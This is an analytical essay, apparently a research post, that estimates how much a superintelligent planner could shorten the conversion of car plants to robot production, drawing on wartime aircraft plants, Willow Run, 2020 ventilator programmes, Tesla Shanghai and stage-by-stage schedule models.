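| More manual workers | 2× | Office workers move to manual jobs |

The product is 12, which Forethought gives as about 10 and calls uncertain.

The factor for better workers depends on instruction closing most of the gap between average and excellent workers, but some of that gap comes from strength, dexterity and motivation. Forethought also notes that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but wages vary with location and danger as well as skill.

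The factor of three for better-run firms probably overlaps with the first factor, because top firms tend to have better workers. They may also have better machines and more popular products. If these advantages accounted for a factor of two, better management would contribute only a factor of 1.5, and the total gain would be sixfold for an average company and less for a well-run one.

Doubling the number of manual workers could relieve shortages across an economy. It would help a single plant much less once every station had an operator, unless the owner added shifts.

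### Whether more output means a faster conversion

Forethought's estimate is for output, and a rise in output doesn't shorten a conversion by the same factor. On a line that finishes a robot every 30 seconds, an assembler who works twice as fast has to wait for the next robot. The owner could employ fewer people, but the line would run no faster until engineers sped up the machines too.

AI direction of workers saves time on tasks limited by how fast people work, including much installation work. Suppose such tasks make up 30% of a conversion's critical path. Tripling each worker's output would make the conversion 1.25 times faster, and a tenfold gain would make it only 1.37 times faster. The rest of the path, which includes curing concrete and running durability tests, would take as long as before.

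The effect on early production could be larger. If AI guidance halved the labour for every robot on an 80% learning curve, about the 12th robot would take as little labour as the 100th would without it. This would matter most for manual assembly lines, since machine faults often slow automated lines during ramp-up.

### Experiments with guided work

Tang, Owen and colleagues (2003) tested augmented reality on 75 people who assembled toy blocks in 56 steps. Some used a printed manual, others saw pictures on a screen or in a headset, and a fourth group saw virtual blocks where the real ones belonged. This last method cut the error rate by 82%. Errors are easy to make with unfamiliar blocks, though, and the test didn't measure how people perform after repeating the job for a week.

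Henderson and Feiner (2011) studied a more realistic task, but with only six participants. Mechanics from the US Marine Corps carried out 18 maintenance jobs inside the turret of an armoured vehicle. They found the right place to work in about half the time when they used augmented reality instead of instructions on a screen, but they didn't finish the jobs themselves any faster.

The best large study of AI advice concerns technical support rather than factory work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 agents who answered questions by chat while an AI system suggested replies. With the AI's help, agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners gained much more, and agents with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced agents became slightly faster,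 but the quality of their work fell slightly.

These results suggest that guidance helps most with unfamiliar work. A crew installing a line meets a different problem at every machine, so it could use guidance all day, while an assembler who repeats the same 30-second task soon memorizes it. The AI in these studies was far weaker than a superintelligence. Better advice should further reduce mistakes and searching, but the Marine mechanics' results show that much of a job can remain once the worker knows what to do.

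### Training Within Industry

The largest test of better instruction was Training Within Industry (TWI), a free American government programme for firms with war contracts. From 1940 to 1945, it offered three courses that taught supervisors how to train new workers (Job Instructions), motivate people and settle disputes (Job Relations), and improve work methods (Job Methods). AllAboutLean describes a standard course as five two-hour sessions for ten people.

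*The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2021) uses records from all 11,575 firms that applied to the programme. There were too few instructors, so 48% of applicants received no training and only 7% received all three courses. Bianchi and Giorcelli could therefore compare trained firms with untrained applicants whose performance had followed similar trends beforehand.

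Productivity at the trained firms rose relative to the others, by 6% within a year and by 27% after ten years. The improvement lasted even though many top managers left after the war. It also spread to the firms' suppliers and customers. A later comment with the same title, *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, reproduced the main findings.

The programme's own figures were much more impressive. *Training for Impact* describes a survey of more than 600 voluntary statements from plants, in which over 86% reported improvements of at least 25% in measures such as output and training time. These figures call for caution because plants with good results had more reason to send in a statement, and a plant can't tell how much it would have improved without the courses. The same caution applies to the large savings that companies advertise from augmented-reality glasses.

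A gain of 6% in the first year is far smaller than Forethought's threefold gain from better organisation. More intensive help can raise productivity further. In a randomised trial, Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave Indian textile plants months of free management consulting, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Neither figure is an upper limit, because a superintelligent manager could advise every worker all day without running short of instructors. But in both trials, firms took time to turn good advice into higher output.

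### Limits on directing people

Some skills take practice, however good the teacher is. A welder has to keep the torch at the right distance from the metal while moving it at a steady speed, and a fitter learns by feel when a bolt is about to strip. AI can point out each mistake as it happens, which should shorten the practice. It could also redesign the job so a fixture holds the part and a machine controls the force.

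Safety limits the work a novice can do on instruction alone. A camera may miss a live cable behind a panel, and a wrong instruction about a five-ton load could kill someone before anyone corrected it. Many places therefore reserve electrical work for licensed workers. An AI could let each electrician supervise more assistants, if the rules allowed it.

People may also refuse to work under constant direction. When Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, so many workers quit that it had to fill each job almost four times that year. In 1914 it roughly doubled their pay to five dollars a day, and turnover fell sharply. Owners in a hurry could also pay people more to accept constant direction, or design the plant to cope with turnover, as Boeing did. If 3% of 6,000 workers leave each month and replacements need three months to reach full speed, about 540 people are learning at any time.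 If replacements needed only two weeks, the number would be about 90.

Employers often need more than the individual worker's consent to monitor work closely. In Germany, an employer needs its works council's agreement to introduce equipment that can monitor staff. In the United States, an employer with a union generally has to bargain over such changes. The wartime programme respected similar limits. Training Within Industry's *More Production Through Training* recommended training "consistent with the terms of their existing labor agreements". Negotiations could take months, though the owner could hold them while toolmakers built the production equipment.

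### When robots can copy a skill

If a robot learns to fit a wiring harness, its owner can copy the software to every robot of the same model. Suppose the skill takes 500 hours of practice. One robot working around the clock would need three weeks, while 100 robots sharing their experience could do it in five hours. Another 10,000 could then receive the skill without practising. Replacement robots would not need training, and a new plant could start with the skills developed at the previous one.

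Skills copied from one robot to another don't always work perfectly. Factories have copied programs between industrial robot arms for decades, but technicians often have to adjust them because fixture positions differ by a few millimetres between cells. Worn joints and new robot models cause similar trouble. Copying also spreads any hidden mistake to every robot at once, so engineers would need to test a new skill on a few machines first.

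Most factory robots today are arms that weld, paint or move parts in fixed positions. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 arms in 2025, compared with about 16,000 humanoids, most of them for research or marketing. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids that year at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where they loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. By the company's count, they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running, or about 72 an hour. The work was useful but consisted of one repeated task. In a 2026 headline, Lambert described Tesla's robots as unable to generalise, meaning that they can't carry a skill over to tasks they haven't practised.

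A factory conversion consists largely of unfamiliar tasks, so robots would have to do much more than repeat one job before they could replace the crews.

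## How fast factories were converted in emergencies

In wars and epidemics, governments have sometimes given factory owners all the money they could use, first claim on materials and quick permission for almost everything. A superintelligent planner with government backing could expect similar help, so the delays that remained in these crash programmes are a guide to those it would still face.

### Preparations before Pearl Harbor

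AI 2027 measures its fivefold speed-up against the switch from cars to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. That switch looks very sudden because American factories made about 3 million cars in 1941 and then only 139 more during the whole war, according to the U.S. Department of War.

Preparations had begun years before the United States entered the war in December 1941. Britain and France started ordering American aircraft in 1938. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, from the official history The Army Air Forces in World War II, reports that the floor space of aircraft, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later. It estimates that the foreign orders brought peak production forward by as much as a year.

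Waiting for contracts caused some of the early delay. In the summer of 1940, manufacturers refused to sign contracts while Congress debated limits on their profits. Seven weeks after Congress voted money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. In August it let manufacturers buy dies, fixtures and other equipment before they had contracts, so that some of the slowest work could start.

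Poor coordination caused further delays. In a 1996 history of the mobilisation, Gropman describes government agencies that had no power to settle disputes. Officials sent businessmen from one division to another, sometimes for weeks, and nobody told President Roosevelt's production advisers which types of aircraft or tank to plan for. A superintelligent planner could have solved these problems quickly, but only if Roosevelt had given it the authority he withheld from his advisers.

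Car makers were also enjoying their best sales since 1929, and none would convert its plants unless its competitors did the same, so the government paid for new plants and tools instead. Cancelling ordinary model changes helped somewhat, because those changes need the same toolmakers. Time reported that General Motors freed $35 million of machine tooling and 15 million hours of work by deciding not to bring out new models.

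Even with this long head start, few weapons were ready in time. None of the combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had built a plane by the day of the attack, and none reached full production before 1943.

### Converting the car plants

The government halted the production of cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the industry had finished most of its conversion by June, less than five months later. This meant that companies had put most of their machines to war work and had completed or nearly completed much of the construction, not that the plants had reached their planned output.

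Car makers claimed they could use only 10% to 15% of their machine tools for weapons, while union leaders and toolmakers estimated 50%. In June 1942, about 66% of the tools were doing war work. This is good evidence that owners can underestimate how much of their equipment they could reuse. However, more than half of the industry's military output in 1941 was vehicles and vehicle parts, which needed little conversion. The share of tools that could make something unfamiliar, such as an aircraft engine, was probably lower than 66%.

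A reused machine may also produce much less than before. Geschelin's *Conversion for War* describes how plants switched over with almost no new machine tools. A connecting rod for the Allison aircraft engine needed 93 operations, compared with 25 for a Cadillac rod. If every operation took equally long, the same machines could make only about a quarter as many rods.

Union leader Walter Reuther proposed in December 1940 that car plants use their idle capacity to build 500 fighters a day. A press account archived as *Debate; Reuther Plan* calls that figure ridiculous because Detroit lacked some of the necessary machine tools and skills. When Ford later began making aircraft engines in a specially built plant, the first test runs showed how hard it was for car makers to meet the tolerances.

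### One shortage after another

Gropman reports that government surveys before the war found that a lack of machine tools was the most serious obstacle to arms production. In the spring of 1941, Ford and three other engine makers were behind schedule because they were waiting for tools. An aircraft plant in Omaha, Nebraska, was supposed to be fully equipped by the start of 1942 but had only half its machine tools, according to *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history.

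The government created a pool of common machine tools and assigned them to the manufacturers that needed them. It also asked Fisher Body, which made dies for General Motors, to build 100 large planing machines because the usual supplier had no spare capacity. The aircraft industry had most of its tools by the end of 1942, and the country had a surplus by mid-1943. Ending the shortage therefore took about two years, even with government money and wartime urgency.

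Aluminium then became the main worry, although manufacturers and officials disagreed about the cause. In March 1943 the head of the government's aircraft production board blamed late deliveries on bad management, while the Army Air Forces blamed a lack of materials. Some companies were hoarding aluminium that others needed. A new system for allocating metals began that spring, and after the summer aluminium limited aircraft production only in isolated cases.

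Experienced managers were scarce too. The five largest aircraft makers employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each five years later. One study quoted in *The Production Record* concluded that the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on how fast the industry could expand. Superintelligent AI could remove this shortage directly, which is a good reason to expect it to convert factories faster than was done in the war.

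The official history also gives average times for getting aircraft and engine plants into full production:

| Project | Time to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, including 18 to the first acceptable aircraft |
| Switching a plant to another type of aircraft | 28 months |
| New engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car-engine plant to aircraft engines | About 23 months |
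| Expanding a plant already in production | 21 months |

The special machinery for an engine plant took about as long to make as a new building, so converting an existing plant took as long as building a new one. Plants changing aircraft types usually kept making the old type while they prepared for the new one, so they were shut down for much less than the 28 months the change took.

These averages shouldn't have surprised William Knudsen, who left the presidency of General Motors to run the production effort. He expected to need 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. Some projects started faster. Chrysler built a tank factory in Michigan in 10 months and was shipping tanks by September 1941, according to WardsAuto.

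### Willow Run

At its bomber plant in Willow Run, Michigan, Ford tried to apply a car maker's methods to a very different product, though in a new building rather than a converted factory. According to Assembly Magazine, a car of the time had 15,000 parts, while the B-24 bomber had 450,000 parts and 360,000 rivets. Ford broke ground in April 1941.

| Date | Output | Months after groundbreaking |
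|---|---|---|
| September 1942 | First bomber | 17 |
| January 1943 | 31 in the month | 21 |
| June 1943 | 190 in the month | 26 |
| April 1944 | One every 63 minutes | 36 |
| August 1944 | Peak of 428 in the month | 40 |

*World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (Treml, 1987) gives the date of the first bomber, and Sherman gives the 1943 figures in a local newspaper. The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart* gives the famous rate of one bomber every 63 minutes. That rate must include only working hours, since 428 bombers in August is one every 104 minutes around the clock.

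More than half of the 40 months came after the first bomber. Ford completed only 56 in 1942. As late as September 1943, Army officials doubted that the company could meet its schedule and suggested that the government take over the plant. The causes of delay fall into several stages:

| Stage | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Design | Ford had to prepare its own drawings, and the Army kept changing the aircraft |
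| Equipment making | The bomber needed more than 30,000 dies, as many as eight or nine car model changes |
| Debugging | Design changes slowed production and sometimes stopped it |
| Hiring and training | Workers lived too far away and were new to the work |

The drawings took four months, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*. The Army then made eight sets of design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and more after the plant opened. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* explains that these changes clashed with Ford's fixed tooling and steel dies. Ford's managers gave this explanation to Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, but he considered it an excuse and wanted bombers.

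A superintelligent planner could have finished the drawings in days. It could also have made flexible tooling for the parts most likely to change and used hard steel dies for the rest. But many later design changes came from combat experience, and no planner could have known in 1941 everything crews would learn by flying the aircraft.

The labour problem was easier to foresee. Ford, the federal government and several local officials assumed that workers would commute to the plant instead of moving nearby. Employment eventually passed 42,000. A good planner would have seen at the start that these workers would need housing, though builders would still have had to put up the houses.

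Ford's expensive tooling later sped up production. Sherman describes a fixture for the middle section of the wing that did nearly 100 machining operations in hours. The aircraft's original maker, Consolidated, needed 19 days and 10,000 hours of labour for the same work. By Assembly Magazine's count, Willow Run made 8,645 bombers, while four other factories together made 9,808. Critics in the aircraft industry still wondered whether simpler methods would have produced the same number sooner and more cheaply.

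### Ventilators in 2020

When Covid-19 reached the United States, hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators. General Motors announced on 20 March 2020 that it would work with Ventec, a small ventilator maker. Four weeks later, the two companies delivered their first ventilators from a General Motors electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. They completed an order for 30,000 at the end of August.

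Ford worked with GE's healthcare division and chose a simple ventilator designed by Airon, a Florida company that had been making about three a day. Ford began production at a parts plant a few miles from Willow Run about three weeks after announcing the plan. It had hoped to make 50,000 by early July but finished them around the end of August. It averaged about 12,000 a month, compared with the 30,000 it had planned.

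Both programmes avoided most of the slow steps in retooling. The ventilators already existed and had regulatory clearance, so engineers didn't have to run years of trials. Regulators also relaxed the rules for changes to parts and production sites. Workers assembled the machines by hand at workbenches, so the plants needed test equipment and fixtures but no giant presses or long automated lines. General Motors asked its own car-parts suppliers to make ventilator parts, which avoided much of the usual search for suppliers.

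Four weeks is a fair estimate of how quickly a company can start making a small, proven product by hand. A planner might also have the first few hundred robots built by hand, but this wouldn't work as well for a line that has to finish a robot every 30 seconds.

The programmes also gave up some quality and value for money. Airon's ventilator ran on compressed gas and needed no electricity, which made it easy to build, but specialists considered it too basic for many of the sickest patients. Most of the machines arrived after the first wave of infections peaked, and many went into a government stockpile.

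### Tesla's Shanghai factory

Denain and Rivière report that Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to building trial cars in eight months. They consider this a useful comparison because assembling cars is more like assembling humanoid robots than most factory work is. They think a new factory in China could be built in 6 to 9 months if cost were not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is usual. Similar projects elsewhere typically take two years or more.

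The eight months in 2019 exclude work done before and after them. Tesla signed an agreement with the city in July 2018, six months before it broke ground. By the end of 2019, it said that the plant could build 3,000 cars a week, not counting battery packs. The project therefore took nearly 18 months from agreement to planned output.

That is still fast, mainly because Tesla had already made its mistakes in America. Shanghai built the Model 3, which had taken Tesla a year to ramp up to 5,000 a week at Fremont. Engineers could leave out the conveyors and robots that had failed there. Tesla said the new line cost about 65% less per car of yearly capacity than the American one. Tesla initially imported most parts, so it didn't have to wait for a full set of local suppliers. Going from trial cars to 3,000 a week took about four months.

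Later robot factories should also save time by copying earlier ones, so copying would account for much of the time that superintelligence appeared to save.

### What demand shocks show

Denain and Rivière also compared how quickly whole industries grew before and after sudden rises in demand. They measured growth with a yearly multiplier (one year's output divided by the previous year's). The last two columns below give the equivalent doubling times.

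| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Ratio | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 37 months | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 30 months | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | No growth | 5 months |
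| Small camera-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 80 months | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | No growth | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière put the ratio at 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases. The ratio describes a change in growth, so it doesn't measure how much faster retooling became. Cases with the same ratio can also differ greatly. American tanks and artillery shells both have a ratio of 1.7, but before the shock, tank output was already doubling every nine months, while shell output wasn't growing at all.

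Output can also grow fast while conversions are slow. American fighter production doubled every eight months during a war in which the average new aircraft plant took 31 months to reach full production.

The ratio is more useful for forecasting an industry's output. Denain and Rivière imagine a demand shock at the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year and output doubles every nine months. Doubling every nine months is a yearly multiplier of 2.5. Raising it by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 for three years gives

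200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million

From past growth rates, they estimate roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. This is higher than the 5 to 15 million they get from looking at factories and gearboxes, so past growth rates alone probably understate the difficulty. But they note that demand for robots that could replace manual workers might be far larger than the demand in any of these shocks, and investors would have a stronger motive to remove each bottleneck.

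### Which stages became shorter

The fastest programmes had a finished product and simple or familiar equipment:

| Programme | Starting point | Time to first unit | Time to high output |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors and Ventec | Existing ventilator, assembled by hand | 4 weeks | 5 months to complete 30,000 |
| Tesla Shanghai | Existing car, copied line | 8 months | 12 months to 3,000 a week |
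| Willow Run | Changing bomber, new special tools | 17 months | 40 months to peak |

The clock starts at the announcement for the ventilators and at groundbreaking for the other two.

Money and priority clearly reduced the time needed for contracting, construction and hiring. The wartime aircraft industry increased its workforce about twentyfold in four years and had no serious trouble finding enough people, though skilled workers remained scarce. Emergency powers did less to speed up building special machinery and ramping up production of an unfamiliar product. Tesla and the ventilator makers kept these stages short mainly because they had little new to design or debug.

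Wartime speed was also expensive. The government paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants, and some of that money was wasted. One plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and delivered two aircraft before the war ended. The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that productivity across American manufacturing fell during the war, as companies struggled with unfamiliar products and disrupted supplies.

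Manufacturers also gave up variety to keep the assembly lines moving. They built standard aircraft and left many changes to separate modification centres, which fitted extra armour, guns or radios. The government eventually opened 28 of these centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. An aircraft that counted as finished at the factory could therefore still need hundreds of hours of work before it was ready for combat.

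Pressure to deliver complete aircraft also left too few spare parts. By the summer of 1941, the Army was using about a fifth of its new planes to supply parts for others. In August 1943 it ordered planned B-24 production cut by up to 200 planes so that factories could make spares. A planner that aimed only to build as many robots as possible could repeat this mistake, leaving many robots unusable for lack of replacement parts such as hands.

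### Five times faster than which interval?

The note by Kokotajlo and Lifland on converting factories five times faster doesn't define when the wartime conversion began or ended. The choice makes a large difference:

| Wartime interval | Length | One-fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| End of car production to most of the industry's conversion | Under 5 months | Under 1 month |
| New aircraft plant to first acceptable aircraft | 18 months | 3.6 months |
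| Car-engine plant to full production of aircraft engines | About 23 months | 4.6 months |
| New aircraft plant to full production | 31 months | 6.2 months |
| Willow Run from groundbreaking to peak | 40 months | 8 months |

The 23-month average for engine plants is the closest match to retooling time, because it covers existing factories and ends at full production. Tesla expects to need 21 months at Fremont, so using the wartime average instead of a modern conversion makes the claim no harder to meet. With either baseline, the planner would have four to five months for the whole job.

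If the claim instead refers to the months between the end of car production and June 1942, the planner would have less than 30 days, whereas Tesla's crews took 46 days just to remove the old line.

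## How far the whole schedule could shrink

To convert a car plant five times faster, a superintelligent planner would have to fit about two years' work into less than five months. A large saving in one stage doesn't guarantee this, because the stages that shrink less then make up more of the schedule.

### A 24-month conversion

The following schedule is illustrative and covers a single plant switching from cars to a new robot. Supplier qualification and training run alongside the other stages, so at first they don't affect the total. For simplicity, the cognitive share includes queues that better scheduling could remove, such as dies waiting between machines in a badly run shop.

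| Stage | Months now | Cognitive share | Months left with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Equipment making | 9 | 30% | 6.3 |
| Installation | 3 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Debugging and ramp-up | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Total | 24 | 46% | 12.9 |

Even if thinking were instant, the conversion would take 12.9 months, a 1.9-fold speed-up. Making the equipment would take almost half of that time.

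The owner could save more by working at night and at weekends. Suppose that half of the remaining time is work that crews normally do 40 hours a week, and the other half is taken up by things that already run day and night, such as furnaces, ships and durability tests. If the crews worked around the clock, their half would shrink from about 6.5 months to 1.5 and the total to 8 months, a factor of 3 overall. If nonstop crews got 20% less done per hour, the total would be about 8.4 months.

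Nonstop work therefore makes the physical part of this schedule about 1.6 times faster. This can be roughly checked against Binder's growth model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where an economy with free labour grows at 0.61 a year if plants keep their present hours, 0.85 if they staff every shift but still stop for maintenance, and 1.38 if they never stop. Growth is thus 1.4 times faster with every shift staffed and 2.3 times faster with no stops. The same speedups would shorten the conversion to 9.3 or 5.7 months, so the assumed 1.6 is reasonable and perhaps slightly generous.

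A factor of five would require finishing in 4.8 months, so the planner would have to save another 3.2.

### Changing the estimates

The total of 24 months has some support. Aircraft-engine plants took about 23 months to convert in the Second World War, and Tesla expects to need nearly 21 at Fremont. The three months allowed for installation is slightly less than Tesla's crews took. The six months allowed for debugging is between the four months Tesla needed in Shanghai and the 12 it needed for the first Model 3 line.

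The months for design and equipment, the cognitive shares and the amount of single-shift work are all judgements. Denain and Rivière give a range for whole conversions but don't divide it into stages. It therefore makes sense to try a wide range of shares:

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | What the high share assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 50% | 80% | 95% | The product already exists |
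| Equipment making | 15% | 30% | 60% | The order skips most queues |
| Installation | 10% | 20% | 40% | Crews almost never wait for each other |
| Debugging and ramp-up | 30% | 50% | 75% | The planner prevents most faults in advance |

These shares give the following retooling times and speed-up factors:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant thinking | 17.6 months (1.4) | 12.9 months (1.9) | 7.2 months (3.3) |
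| Instant thinking, and half of the rest nonstop | 10.9 months (2.2) | 8.0 months (3.0) | 4.5 months (5.4) |

Only the most favourable combination shortens the schedule more than fivefold. If work ran nonstop, thinking and avoidable queues would have to make up about 68% of the critical path for the schedule to shrink by a factor of five. Their share matters most in equipment making, where raising it from 30% to 60% would save 2.7 months. Doubling their share in installation would save only 0.6 months.

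### When suppliers hold up the line

Suppose qualification starts when the design is ready and takes ten months: one to find suppliers and sign contracts, one to make sample parts, seven to run a robot hand for 5,000 hours, and one for paperwork. In the original schedule, making and installing equipment takes 12 months, so qualification finishes two months before debugging begins.

Instant thinking removes the search and the paperwork, leaving eight months of qualification. Equipment making and installation now take 8.7 months, so the suppliers are ready only three weeks before the equipment is installed. If the owner also adopts nonstop work, those two stages take 5.4 months, but the hands still need seven months on the test stand, so qualification becomes the critical path.

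If the company refused to debug the line with unproven parts, it would then need 10.6 months, shortening the schedule by a factor of 2.3. If it debugged the line with those parts anyway and stored the robots until the test ended, it would need 8.7 months, a factor of 2.7. To shorten the schedule further, the company would have to start with a proven hand, find a shorter test that it can trust, or sell robots before it knows how long they last.

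Hiring could also become a bottleneck. The eight-month schedule leaves about 27 weeks before debugging starts, so the plant that took 36 weeks to hire and train 6,000 people would have to hire nearly 300 a week instead of 200. One rich company could probably manage that, especially if it kept the car plant's workers.

### One factory, hundreds at once, and a second wave

The middle estimates are for a typical plant under normal conditions. A planner's results would also depend on how many other plants were converting and on what earlier conversions had achieved.

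| Case | Retooling time | Factor compared with 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| One favoured factory, waiting for the life test | 8.7 to 10.6 months | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| One favoured factory, not waiting | 5.9 months | 4.0 |
| Hundreds at once | 20 to 25 months | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Second wave, with robot labour | 3.1 to 4.5 months | 5.4 to 7.8 |

A favoured factory gets toolmakers and crews first. The calculation therefore uses the high shares for equipment and installation, uses the middle shares for the rest, and assumes that half of the physical work runs nonstop. Because reducer gearboxes are scarce, the figures apply to a smaller line than Fremont's or a robot with fewer reducers.

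If hundreds of owners convert at the same time, priority no longer helps. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and prices of physical goods to rise before they fall. Idle factories would restart because manufacturing would suddenly be more profitable. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, each industry's output depends on the capital it has already installed, so money alone can't suddenly increase the output of machine tools.

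If the rush added a 12-month queue for equipment, ordinary managers would need 36 months, about 1.4 times the 24.9 months a superintelligent planner would need. The planner's conversion would still take slightly longer than an ordinary one does today. If AI also raised toolmakers' output by 70%, the queue would shrink to about seven months and the planner's total to 20.

Parts would be even scarcer. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory can make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, after discounting the target of Agility, an American robot maker, by 40%. At that rate, a plant the size of Ford's in Louisville could make 270,000 a year, and a hundred such plants could make 27 million. That is almost twice the top of their range for 2030, which depends on a very large expansion of reducer output. They expect component shortages to ease only after the first year or so.

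In the second wave, the robot has already passed its durability tests, engineers can copy most of the line, and toolmakers have expanded. The high shares now apply to every stage. If half of the remaining work runs nonstop, the conversion takes 4.5 months. If robot crews could do three-quarters of that work nonstop, the conversion would take 3.1 months.

Some of this gain comes from copying, which people can do too. Compared with the nearly 18 months Tesla needed in Shanghai, the schedule is shorter by a factor of 4.0 to 5.8. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion of his estimates, Todd doubts that robot labour would make a huge difference at first, since plenty of people are available. He thinks running everything day and night might help. Running robots constantly also means more repairs. One participant calculates that a car driven 20 hours a day would need about 22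 times as much maintenance as the average American car.

AI 2027's fivefold speed-up applies to more than one favoured factory but fewer than hundreds. Making its million robots a month would take 12 lines with Fremont's planned output, or about 44 plants the size of Louisville at Denain and Rivière's density. These factories would be among the first converted and would compete with one another for reducers and tools. A twofold or threefold speed-up seems more likely for them, and a fivefold one seems more plausible for the plants that follow.

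Todd's range of 2 to 10 covers the whole scale-up to a billion robots a year. A factor of two seems achievable over several waves, because later conversions would be much faster than early ones. A factor of ten would require each conversion to take 2.4 months, or many more conversions to run at once. None of the cases above reaches that speed, and running more conversions at once makes the queues longer.

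### Would the planner keep the same schedule?

The calculations so far assume that a faster thinker would do the same physical work as today's engineers. A good planner would change that work, so calculations based on fixed shares probably understate what it could achieve.

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo imagines a superintelligence that studies two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, along with the blueprints and prototypes of current robots. Within a week it produces a plan for refitting existing factories to make about a million slightly better robots a year, and carrying out the plan takes six months. That would be almost four times as fast as the 24-month schedule, though the superintelligence starts with a working robot.

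He also argues from the success of Musk's companies. SpaceX seems to him to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, so he infers that bottlenecks didn't prevent a gain of that size. He thinks a superintelligence should be at least as far ahead of Musk as Musk is of his competitors. Todd replied that another fivefold speed-up sounded plausible, but that he wanted to see an analysis of the bottlenecks.

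Retooling gives this argument some support. Tesla produced its first production-quality robots at Fremont nearly nine months after announcing the conversion, whereas Ford took about three times as long, 28 months, to reopen Oakville, although it was in less of a hurry. But Tesla is already run by Musk, and its schedule to planned output is still nearly 21 months. A fast company has also removed some of the delays that a superintelligence would otherwise remove, so the gains from a fast company and from superintelligence don't simply multiply.

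The planner could overlap some stages of the work. Toolmakers could make the parts of the line that are unlikely to change while engineers tested prototypes, which would take the last 1.2 months of design off the critical path. Engineers could debug half of the line while crews installed the rest, saving 1.5 months. In the middle estimate, these overlaps would shorten the schedule from 12.9 months to 10.2, or to 6.3 with nonstop work. For the favoured factory that didn't wait for the life test, they would shorten it from 5.9 months to 4.3, for an overall speedup of 5.6 times.

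It could also change the product. If a redesign eliminates a fraction d of the physical work and thinking takes no time, the speed-up formula becomes

S = 1/((1 − c)(1 − d))

where c is the cognitive share of the old schedule. With c at 46%, the redesign would have to eliminate about 63% of the physical work to reach a factor of five. If half of the remaining work ran nonstop, 40% would be enough. With the overlaps as well, the planner would need to eliminate only about a quarter.

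A quarter doesn't seem unreasonable. Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that manufacturers chose today's methods, which save labour and use equipment that lasts for decades, when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. An owner who valued speed above everything could accept machines that took less time to build and wore out sooner, or design around the equipment with the longest queues.

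A factor of five is therefore possible for one factory with exceptional priority, but only if several favourable assumptions all hold. Overlap also means that a late design change could waste tools, and a simpler robot needs new tests.

### Capacity and consent

Binder gives a reason to worry less about bottlenecks. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of labour. This reasoning works for total output but helps much less with a single schedule, because 20 times as many people can't make concrete harden or a gearbox wear out any faster. They could make more gearboxes, but only once someone had built the extra machines.

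Consent is a similar constraint, and it matters more as everything else gets faster. Suppose permits and union negotiations take up two months of the critical path in an ordinary conversion that now takes 26 months. If the planner cuts the other 24 months to eight, the conversion takes ten months, a fifth of which is spent on permits and negotiations. The whole schedule is then 2.6 times faster, compared with 3 times for the part the planner shortened.

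A superintelligence might persuade officials to act sooner, but other companies would also have to cooperate. A participant in the discussion of Todd's estimates recalls that Musk had trouble persuading manufacturers even to make car doors in an unusual shape. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee points to Waymo. Its driverless cars work, but he expects them to take years to replace most taxis, partly because of factories and regulatory approval. But a factory owner may need permission in only one city, while Waymo needs it in many.

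Binder thinks competition would weaken such restrictions. If one American state kept the robots out, investors would build in another, and countries would face the same pressure. An owner can't move an existing car plant across a border, so this pressure is stronger for new factories. Competition is most credible from China, where new plants go up so quickly that Denain and Rivière see little advantage in converting old ones.

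### A minimum generation time

If each conversion produced better machines and robots for the next, so that every round took less time than the one before, would retooling time keep falling towards zero? The philosopher Toby Ord studies a similar question for AI systems that design better AI systems. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he calls the time taken to go once around a feedback loop its generation time.

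In many mathematical models, progress is continuous and can accelerate until it becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord instead treats it as a series of steps. If the nth step takes a time Tₙ, infinite growth by a fixed date requires the total

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

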